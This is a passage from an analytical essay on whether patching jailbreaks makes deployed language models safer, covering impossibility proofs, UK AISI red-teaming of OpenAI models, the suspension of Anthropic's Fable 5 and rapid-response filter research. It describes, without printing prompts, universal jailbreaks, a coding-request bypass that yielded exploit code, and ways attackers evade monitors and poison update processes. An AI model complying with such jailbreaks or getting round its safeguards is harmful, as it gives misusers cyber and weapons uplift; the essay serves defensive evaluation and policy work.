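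The proof shows that such a model exists, using one the researchers built for the purpose. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, which exploited a kind of flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The theft is a fair warning that such flaws can matter in practice, but it does not show that today's chatbots behave like the constructed model.

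Another of their theorems covers output filters, even those with more computing power than the model. It relies on harm that is itself difficult to recognise, as in their example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The researchers point out that if harm were easy to recognise in the output, an effective filter would be easy to build. The theorem's relevance to misuse therefore depends on the subject. An expert can probably recognise instructions for a known poison more easily than the effects of the business plan.

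Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot ensure safety on their own. A model that solves the puzzle can read the request hidden in it, and its training may still make it refuse. But adaptive attacks have easily defeated refusal training in tests, so having the model judge requests does not solve the problem by itself either.

A defence can also rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that if a rule for rewriting a finite set of prompts leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one, at least two different prompts must come out identical. This does not rule out an effective defence, because a rule that replaced every unsafe prompt with the same harmless sentence would satisfy the theorem and stop every attack. Such a rule is difficult to apply because the defence must recognise which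 prompts are unsafe.

### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the broadest claim of impossibility. In a May 2026 article in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, he extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI. Gödel showed that a consistent, finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements about arithmetic unproved. According to NIST, Vassilev's proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

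In the preprint, Vassilev models the guardrails as a checker that accepts a statement only if it receives a valid proof of it. If prompts can be any length, a policy forbids infinitely many of them, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt produces another forbidden prompt. For a forbidden prompt x and a number n, he considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

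Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found such an x, and print it. The program would need about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code, so for a large enough n it would be shorter than n bits. But the checker had just verified that no program that short outputs x. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even when it is true.

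This argument establishes a limit on what the checker can prove about the length of programs. The step from there to jailbreaks is much weaker. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that prints it. In fact, the preprint defines the forbidden prompts in the proof as ones that the policy blocks. The general claim also has a simple counterexample in a system that refuses every prompt, which has only one rule and which no prompt can defeat. To exclude that useless system, the proof would need to assume that the guardrails let legitimate requests through, which it does not.

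Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. He points out that developers have far fewer rules than there are possible prompts, but one rule can cover an enormous number of prompts. His claim that no organisation could test every prompt that fits in a modern system is stronger. His conclusion that useful guardrails will always have holes may well be right, but the repeated failures in adaptive tests are better evidence for it than this theorem.

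### An attack that exists may still be hard to find

Even a correct proof that some successful prompt exists would do little to show how hard one is to find. An attacker who tries one random prompt per second will succeed after about 17 minutes on average if one prompt in a thousand works. If one in a trillion works, the average is more than 30,000 years, so the system is still breakable in principle but not in practice by random guessing.

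Real attackers do not choose prompts at random, and a good search can be far faster than random guessing. Even so, the risk of misuse depends on the resources the search requires. NIST notes that Vassilev's proof does not show attackers how to find new exploits, and Vassilev wants defenders to make the search require more resources than attackers have. Whether patches can do that depends partly on how many other attacks remain.

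### Does the supply of attacks run out?

Suppose there are N classes of attack and a developer has patched k of them. An attacker picks a class at random for each try, without remembering earlier failures. Every unpatched class works, and every patched class fails. The chance of success on each try is (N − k)/N, so the average number of tries before success, including the successful one, is

N/(N − k).

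| Attack classes (N) | Classes patched (k) | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 15 | 4 |
| 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 1.0015 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 4 |

With 20 classes of attack, patching 15 of them means an attacker needs four times as many tries on average. With 10,000 classes, patching 15 makes almost no difference, and the developer would have to patch 7,500 to quadruple the number of tries. An attacker who remembers which classes have failed does slightly better, needing an average of 3.5 tries instead of 4 in the 20-class case.

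The number of attack classes, N, is hard to estimate for language models because researchers have no agreed way to separate one class from another. Attackers can also combine known techniques. Twenty techniques make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and patching each technique individually may not stop a combination. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that combinations of simple, publicly available techniques still defeated the safeguards of two out of four frontier models.

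The model understates the effect of patches that generalise, because it assumes that each patch removes only one class of attack. If every patch instead removed 10% of the remaining classes, fifteen patches would leave about 21% of them. The attacker would then need almost five tries on average, whether there were originally 20,000 classes or 20 million, because the average depends on the share of classes each patch removes.

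It also assumes that every class of attack is equally easy to find and use. Suppose five methods take an hour each and thousands of others take a week. Patching the five easy methods barely reduces the number of available attacks, but it increases the time an attacker needs from an hour to a week. This is probably the strongest argument for patching known jailbreaks, since the first methods people discover and share are likely to include the easiest ones. The benefit disappears if someone finds a difficult method and publishes it in a form anyone can use.

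### The same dispute about software

Security researchers have argued for two decades about whether patching uses up the flaws in a program. If it does, people should find flaws more slowly as the program ages. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no clear evidence of this, and the data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods. This was enough to question whether the effort spent finding and fixing flaws was making software noticeably safer, though it did not show that the rate was constant.

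Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from seven and a half years of data on the OpenBSD operating system. Code that had not changed since the start of their study still made up 61% of the system and contained 62% of the reported flaws. They found strong statistical evidence that reports of flaws in this old code were becoming less frequent, but the decline was slow. Ozment had predicted an earlier and faster decline in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, and he later added a note correcting the estimate.

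More recent data also support the view that patching depletes a program's flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues tracked OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox web browser for nine in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, and found that both became more secure. They also found that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did. Removing old flaws evidently contributed to the improvement, but new code can introduce more.

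Counts of reports or fixes are an imperfect measure of how many flaws remain, because they also depend on how much effort people put into finding and fixing them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the project behind Firefox, and smaller numbers for two other programs. At Mozilla, the number of people making fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A drop in fixes could therefore mean that fewer flaws remained or that fewer people were fixing them. Jailbreak reports have the same problem, made worse by bursts of attention when a company launches a new model or offers a reward.

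The OpenBSD result is reasonably good evidence that patching can reduce the number of flaws left in code that otherwise stays the same. But general-purpose AI systems rarely stay the same for seven years, because developers replace or retrain their main models far more often. A filter that a developer keeps and improves across several models might have fewer flaws over time, as OpenBSD's old code did, but only if further training preserves its defenses against earlier attacks.

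## What happened when developers patched deployed models?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of patching their models' safeguards while outside experts attacked them. Many of these experts work for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that looks for jailbreaks and reports them to the developer. The institute attacked some systems again after the developer had changed them. These repeat attacks come closest to a direct test of whether patches make the next jailbreak harder to find.

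### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the July release of ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, and the August release of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the institute looked for universal jailbreaks in a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the prototype, and the institute tried again. The two teams met about once a week.

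The testers had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse and the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and OpenAI turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent, all of which OpenAI patched before release.

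Some weaknesses were in the product's configuration, which let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the configuration to prevent this. It also corrected mistakes in how the system enforced its policy, trained some classifiers further, and tested its monitoring against universal jailbreaks the institute found.

The repeat attacks suggest that the fixes helped. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably have been caught and eventually banned. This is plausible, but the testers' accounts were exempt from bans, so they did not find out whether someone with several accounts could have finished developing an attack.

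OpenAI also recruited 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to attack ChatGPT agent. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system over two weeks and found three vulnerabilities that got past some layers of defence but not all.

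OpenAI tested an updated monitor on jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and on cases close to the boundary of what the policy allows. The updated monitor caught 84% of the content it should have blocked, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, so these rates would not apply to ordinary conversations.

Conventional security flaws in the same product took less time to fix. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, combined two such flaws with an attack on the model and gained control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, whereas its work with UK AISI on the biological safeguards went on for months. In an attack like CAISI's, the user is the victim, not the attacker, so the result is weak evidence about misuse, but it is consistent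 with Anthropic's view that software flaws are generally easier to patch than jailbreaks.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, measures safeguards by how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested, and the jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. But in some cases the search took much longer on newer systems. For biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak another released six months later.

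The two times measure different kinds of work, because the expert on the first system only had to find and apply a public attack, while the experts on the second had to invent a new one. If patching known jailbreaks works, it should produce this difference, since it removes the methods that need no invention. But UK AISI also credits new forms of safety training and extra real-time monitoring, and comparing two finished systems cannot separate these causes. The institute does not name the systems, so they may even come from different developers.

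In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the institute, Davies (2025) calls the time needed to find a jailbreak a rough measure. On one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards in one field while users post harmful answers from the same model in another.

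Davies attributes the improvement mainly to the money and effort that companies put into defences. In a public competition that the institute ran with Gray Swan AI, a security company, a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands messages that a weaker monitoring model does not. Ball and colleagues had shown in theory how an attacker could exploit such a gap.

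Davies says that each time developers made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks. The seven hours may therefore understate how much stronger the safeguards had become, because experts using the attacks of six months earlier might have needed longer. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer still. But the experts did succeed, and Davies thinks developers are a long way from stopping determined attackers.

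### GPT-5.5 and the fix that nobody at the institute could check

By the spring of 2026, the institute was also testing OpenAI's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to OpenAI, the jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request the company had supplied for the test, including requests that the model works through over many turns.

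OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. The institute could not check the final configuration because the version it received was set up incorrectly. OpenAI says the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak it had verified from other outside testers' work, but it does not say this about the institute's jailbreak.

Even if that claim is correct, it describes a static test, because people had developed those attacks against earlier versions. Configuration errors had also let harmful material past moderation on ChatGPT agent, so a test of the version users receive is useful.

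### GPT-5.6 and the jailbreaks in every round

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) covers three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI added classifiers to Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, that read internal activations as the models generate text. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a further check determines whether to block it. OpenAI says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

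UK AISI tested these safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI made changes in response to each set of findings. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often after only hours of work. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model appeared to be as capable as before on public tests of offensive cyber skill.

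Before the launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI promised more joint testing but does not say that the institute retested the final version.

The testers again had more information than an ordinary attacker would. They knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the monitoring model's reasoning, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each message. An ordinary attacker has to guess which safeguard blocked a message and why. The same search would probably take that attacker much longer, and the failed attempts could lead OpenAI to restrict or ban the account.

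Four private organisations also attacked the system for more than a month, starting on 3 June. They had similar access and focused on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before launch.

### 700,000 hours of automated search

OpenAI's own search for universal jailbreaks used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, or about a month on a thousand of them. Programs proposed and refined attacks by several methods, including reinforcement learning. OpenAI then tried the best attack on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counted a success only if the model solved the task and no safeguard stopped it over hundreds of interactions with its tools.

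| Condition | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the safeguards first tested | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after further changes | 0% |

The first two rows show that the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability, whereas many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The fall to 10% therefore came from the safeguards.

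Safeguards that block only a small share of interactions can still stop most long tasks. Suppose a task takes 200 interactions, and the safeguards independently block 1% of them. The chance that all 200 get through is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A model that would otherwise solve 83% of the tasks would then solve about 11%, close to the 10% that OpenAI measured. Repeated attempts help an attacker who needs only one success, but a task is harder to complete the more steps it has if every step must succeed.

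The calculation holds only if one block ends the task. An attacker who can reword the blocked step and try again is much more likely to finish. A jailbreak that works on one step is also likely to work on the next, so long tasks are less of an obstacle than the calculation implies. UK AISI's best attacks were universal and worked over long tasks, although OpenAI argues that the effort rises exponentially for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each step.

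The fall from 10% to 0% applies only to the attack that OpenAI had already found, and the institute's experts kept finding others. Their success suggests that a large automated search cannot replace a few skilled people, at least when those people can see how the safeguards respond.

Most of the progress on GPT-5.6 seems to have been in the safeguards around the model. When OpenAI removed those safeguards to test the models' own resistance to jailbreaks, Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The share of safe answers to the most dangerous biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, even though OpenAI had added training examples for areas where earlier models were weak. Over the same period, the share of harmless biology requests that the model refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%.

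On sets of difficult examples, the monitors caught 94.8% of the biological content they should have flagged and 80.6% of the cyber content. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so the gap only suggests that the monitors were better at biology. It is consistent with the institute's earlier finding that developers had defended biology best.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

While testers were attacking GPT-5.6, one of Anthropic's models was taken out of service because of a single narrow jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

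Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, none of them found a universal jailbreak. The company had warned that narrower jailbreaks would exist and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

Researchers at Amazon then reported a way round the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities with what Anthropic describes as essentially an ordinary coding request. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the report, the government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the launch.

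The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

The government had treated a jailbreak of a very capable model as grounds to cut off access immediately. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government applied that standard to everyone. Anthropic said it supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and transparent procedures. It also said the government did not explain the security concern in detail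 in its letter and had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had not given anyone a new ability. On the day of the order, it said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After fuller testing, it reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It also reported that all eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

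Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The method is still a sensible way to measure uplift, because an attacker gains almost nothing by getting code from Fable 5 if eight other models can produce the same code.

The comparison is less informative about what else the technique could do. Strong and weak models will both find a simple vulnerability, so testing them on one cannot show how they differ. To learn whether the technique unlocked Mythos 5's special abilities, a tester would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its published comparison covers only the findings in Amazon's report.

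The dispute was partly about what the safeguards were for. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding a vulnerability only if other widely available models would miss it, because defenders need to find vulnerabilities too. By that standard, the Amazon researchers had got the model to do something that Anthropic blocked purely as a precaution. According to Anthropic, the government did not account for that distinction in its order.

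### The patch and its price

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour it described. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change, which makes the Fable 5 patch one of the few in the record that an outside body examined in its final form. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong, but it reports their verdict in its own words and without numbers. The 99% figure applies to the reported technique, and the company gives no figure for altered versions of it or for attackers who have studied the new classifier.

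The extra false positives made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming, although Anthropic does not say how many there were. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that users had already complained about the model's restrictions when it was first released. Anthropic had accepted many false positives in cybersecurity and biology from the start, and its safety margin in cybersecurity was larger than on any earlier model.

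The patch probably did not add much safety. When the classifier blocks a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. If that is right, the patch mostly kept people from getting from Fable 5 what they could still get from Opus 4.8. The patch would be more useful if the technique could also have uncovered harder vulnerabilities, but Anthropic denies that it could.

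The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available for three days before the suspension, returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that governments and developers could use the same measure when they disagreed about one.

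### Rising cost, repeated failure, or both?

In biology, experts needed far longer to break the best safeguards than they had six months earlier, but they still broke every system they tested. In cybersecurity, the failures are just as clear, but any increase in the effort required is less clear. The institute needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and then often only hours to find each new jailbreak of GPT-5.6, which had more safeguards. Differences in the testers' access or skill could hide an improvement, and OpenAI does not give a time for each round. Still, if each patch had made the next jailbreak much harder to find, the institute would probably have done noticeably worse in later rounds.

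Fable 5 is the best candidate for an exception. Thousands of hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, compared with six hours in the case where one was found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first adds up everyone's time, including time that many people spent on the same unsuccessful ideas, while the second is the time behind one success. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, the difference is too large to dismiss. Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak by 30 June, three weeks after the launch.

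That strength cannot be attributed to patching alone. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch, and it chose to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Neither company publishes both the time to jailbreak and the false positive rate for the same system, so it is hard to tell how much of the strength came from blocking more requests.

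Better evidence that the benefits of patching accumulate comes from the 2025 work on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The same team attacked OpenAI's safeguards after successive rounds of fixes, and the attacks became harder to develop and more likely to attract attention. OpenAI was also making other improvements during those months, but many of them were direct responses to the institute's reports.

Anthropic's complaint about the government's standard also looks stronger after the release of GPT-5.6. A narrow jailbreak kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days. Eight days after it returned, OpenAI announced the broad release of GPT-5.6, although the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round and expected more. A rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would have stopped GPT-5.6 too. The government could reasonably hold Fable 5 to a stricter standard if its underlying model, Mythos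 5, was more dangerous, and Anthropic does claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. But the severity of the jailbreak should also count, and the known jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were much broader.

OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on old jailbreaks, which can show whether the model has lost an earlier fix but not how long a new attack would take. Measuring that would require the same experts to attack each patched version from scratch with the same access, and the developer to publish how many hours they needed and what share of harmless requests each version blocked.

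## Can patching work if it is fast enough?

Even if attackers can always find another jailbreak, each one is useful only until the developer blocks it. A developer who notices new jailbreaks quickly and patches them within hours might leave attackers too little time to do much harm. This is the strongest argument for patching, because it does not require an unbreakable safeguard.

### Rapid response

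In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed putting more effort into patching jailbreaks quickly after they appear, because outsiders had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. The developer observes a few successful attacks. A language model then writes many variants that ask for other harmful things in the same style, which the researchers call jailbreak proliferation. The developer uses these variants, along with harmless prompts, to update a defence, and then tests it on new attacks.

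The researchers assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if the check is too slow or expensive to run beforehand. The first people to use a new jailbreak therefore still get their answers.

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six jailbreaking strategies. For each strategy they made three sets of attacks, using 100 different harmful requests for each set. The defence learned from examples in the first set. The second set used the same strategy, and the third used a variant the defence had never seen. The researchers protected three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with an input classifier, and had a language model write 1,000 variants for each strategy. They compared five ways of using those generated variants.

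| Method | What the update does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier | Best on both seen strategies and unseen variants |
| Regex | Writes text patterns to block | Strong on seen strategies, much weaker on unseen variants |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on unseen variants |
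| Guard Few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks | Lost less of its effect on unseen variants than Regex or Embedding |
| Defense Prompt | Adds protective text to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on unseen variants, but gained little from extra examples |

Given one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate by 99.6% relative to its level before the update on the same strategies, and by 93.6% on the unseen variants. Without the generated variants, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks on average across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% when it had all 1,000 per strategy.

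All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Guard Fine-tuning caused the smallest increase, but Peng and colleagues had also trained its classifier on harmless prompts from WildChat. They acknowledge that this probably helped, so the classifier might block more harmless requests from users whose questions differ from those in WildChat.

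The unseen variants made the test harder than a repeat of known attacks, but the researchers had chosen them in advance, and nobody studied the updated classifier to find a way past it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a developer responds may be able to design attacks around that response.

### Updating filters on real traffic

The models in that experiment are now old, but later studies have tested the same idea on attacks that appeared over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

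They then retrained the detector every week, using its own predictions as the labels for new examples. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, with false positives held at 0.1%, which was as good a result as retraining with human labels. It worked because most jailbreaks changed slowly. Of the 3,900 in the data, 3,000 came from 76 published methods, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests. A detector that fails to recognise an entirely new method will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

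For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second tool that detects universal jailbreaks by their effect. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, the tool separates the jailbreak from the request and tests it with ten other harmful requests of different kinds. If the model's answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the tool flags the prompt. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. It was less accurate than the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the detector missed. A person could then confirm that a flagged prompt contained a universal jailbreak before anyone retrained a filter on it.

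Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has since put a fast update process into production for the filter it sells to other businesses. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Staff confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models then generate and check roughly 4,000 training examples in eight hours, and retraining takes six. The whole cycle takes 16 hours, or 24 if the filter needs a further round of correction. Sangfor's staff previously spent 40 to 90 hours on each threat.

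Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. It failed to close an attack in a language with little available text, because the models that write the training examples are weak in such languages. After two failed attempts, the system handed that threat to Sangfor's staff.

These updates often reduced false positives too. Sangfor's original filter caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but only because it blocked most role-play prompts, including 66.9% of harmless ones. The updated filter caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. On gambling, which the original filter had not been trained to cover, the update raised the share of harmful requests caught from 42.6% to 98.9% and cut the false positive rate from 17.8% to 1.5%.

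Sangfor also seems to have kept its earlier protection as it added new patches. For each update, it trains a new filter on examples retained from every earlier threat. The filter scored 96.7 out of 100 on the first threat after the update for that threat, and 96.2 five updates later, on a measure that combines missed attacks and false positives. This suggests that a developer can preserve earlier protection by keeping the training examples, at least over a few months.

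Ming and colleagues report on their own system, which handles only single messages or exchanges. Their test sets include attacks rebuilt from three published methods, and the final filter scored between 92 and 97 on these. But the published attacks were not aimed at Sangfor's updated filter, so this was another static test. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it.

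When Kim and colleagues retrained models on ten successful attacks, a new search for attacks took longer but still succeeded. UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks after every round of changes to GPT-5.6. Both results suggest that a fast patch can block a known method without stopping an attacker from finding another.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) warns that attackers can also target the update process. Ming and colleagues keep a human confirmation step partly to make such interference harder. According to *DARWIN* (2026), widely used guard models are not updated after deployment.

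### How often is a jailbreak available?

Suppose that attackers find new jailbreaks at random at an average rate r, and that each one works for an average time T before a patch stops it. At any moment, the average number of working jailbreaks is rT. The chance that at least one works is

1 − exp(−rT).

If attackers find two jailbreaks a month and each lasts three days, or a tenth of a month, then rT = 0.2 and the chance is about 18%. If each lasts a month, rT = 2 and the chance is about 86%. The table gives the chance for other rates and lifetimes.

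| New jailbreaks per month | Each lasts 1 day | 3 days | 1 week | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 39% |
| 2 | 6% | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| 7.6 | 22% | 53% | 83% | over 99% |

The last rate comes from the 76 published methods that Piet and colleagues collected over about ten months of 2023. It is only a rough guide to how often someone breaks a particular model today. The methods came from one public website, and the count leaves out any that people kept private.

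These percentages are also the share of time during which at least one jailbreak works. Consider a misuser who needs 14 days of access to complete a long project, hears of every jailbreak immediately and can stop and restart work. With two new jailbreaks a month, the project takes about 16 days if each jailbreak lasts a month, but about 77 days if each lasts three days. Fast patching therefore slows a long project considerably, and each time the misuser returns to the system, the developer has another chance to notice the account.

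A misuser who needs only one answer can wait for the next jailbreak. If none works today and attackers find two a month, the average wait is 15 days, however quickly the developer patches each one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can directly cause serious harm.

In the model, discoveries are independent, their rate stays constant and a patch fully stops the jailbreak. In practice, r falls if a patch also blocks related methods that nobody has found, and rises if attackers search harder whenever they lose a method. Every jailbreak in the model is also equally harmful and available to everyone, so the model overstates the danger from a narrow method that one person keeps secret.

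Its most important assumption is that the developer eventually learns of every jailbreak. T starts when an attacker first has a working method, whereas Sangfor's 16 hours start when staff confirm the threat. Suppose the developer patches nine jailbreaks in ten within three days but misses every tenth one for six months. The average lifetime is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 180, or 20.7 days. At two new jailbreaks a month, at least one jailbreak works about 75% of the time. Even if the developer patched the nine instantly, that share would fall only to 70%. In this example, finding the missed jailbreaks sooner would help far more than patching the others faster.

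### Who tells the developer?

Peng and colleagues point out that developers may get an early warning if people try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making a model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Monitoring is more useful if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of criminals. A careful attacker may leave fewer signs, so developers also need outsiders to report the jailbreaks they find.

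Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers make jailbreaks unnecessarily difficult to report. They found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report one. Both companies run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the report by criteria the researcher cannot see.

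Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either had no programme or had one that covered conventional security flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers and has personal contacts at others. He says companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to act.

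Both men work in the field they want developers to open up, and they describe some of these disputes from only one side. But the missing reporting routes are easy to check, and researchers need to reach the right team to help it patch anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from acknowledging reports, since a written record of a known danger could help someone suing them. That motive does not show why any particular report went unanswered.

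Non-disclosure agreements make sense while a jailbreak still works, because criminals could use a published method before the developer blocks it. But the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe also apply more broadly. Anthropic's bounty forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If not, an agreement meant to protect the public could shorten the time a jailbreak works on one company's model while letting it work for longer on another's.

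Traditional software security has a compromise that fits this problem better. A researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company a few months to fix it, and can then publish. In the meantime, the researcher can tell others who are affected. Anthropic adopted something similar for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 after the model's temporary withdrawal. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. But Anthropic does not pay for these reports and has not extended the arrangement to biological or chemical weapons.

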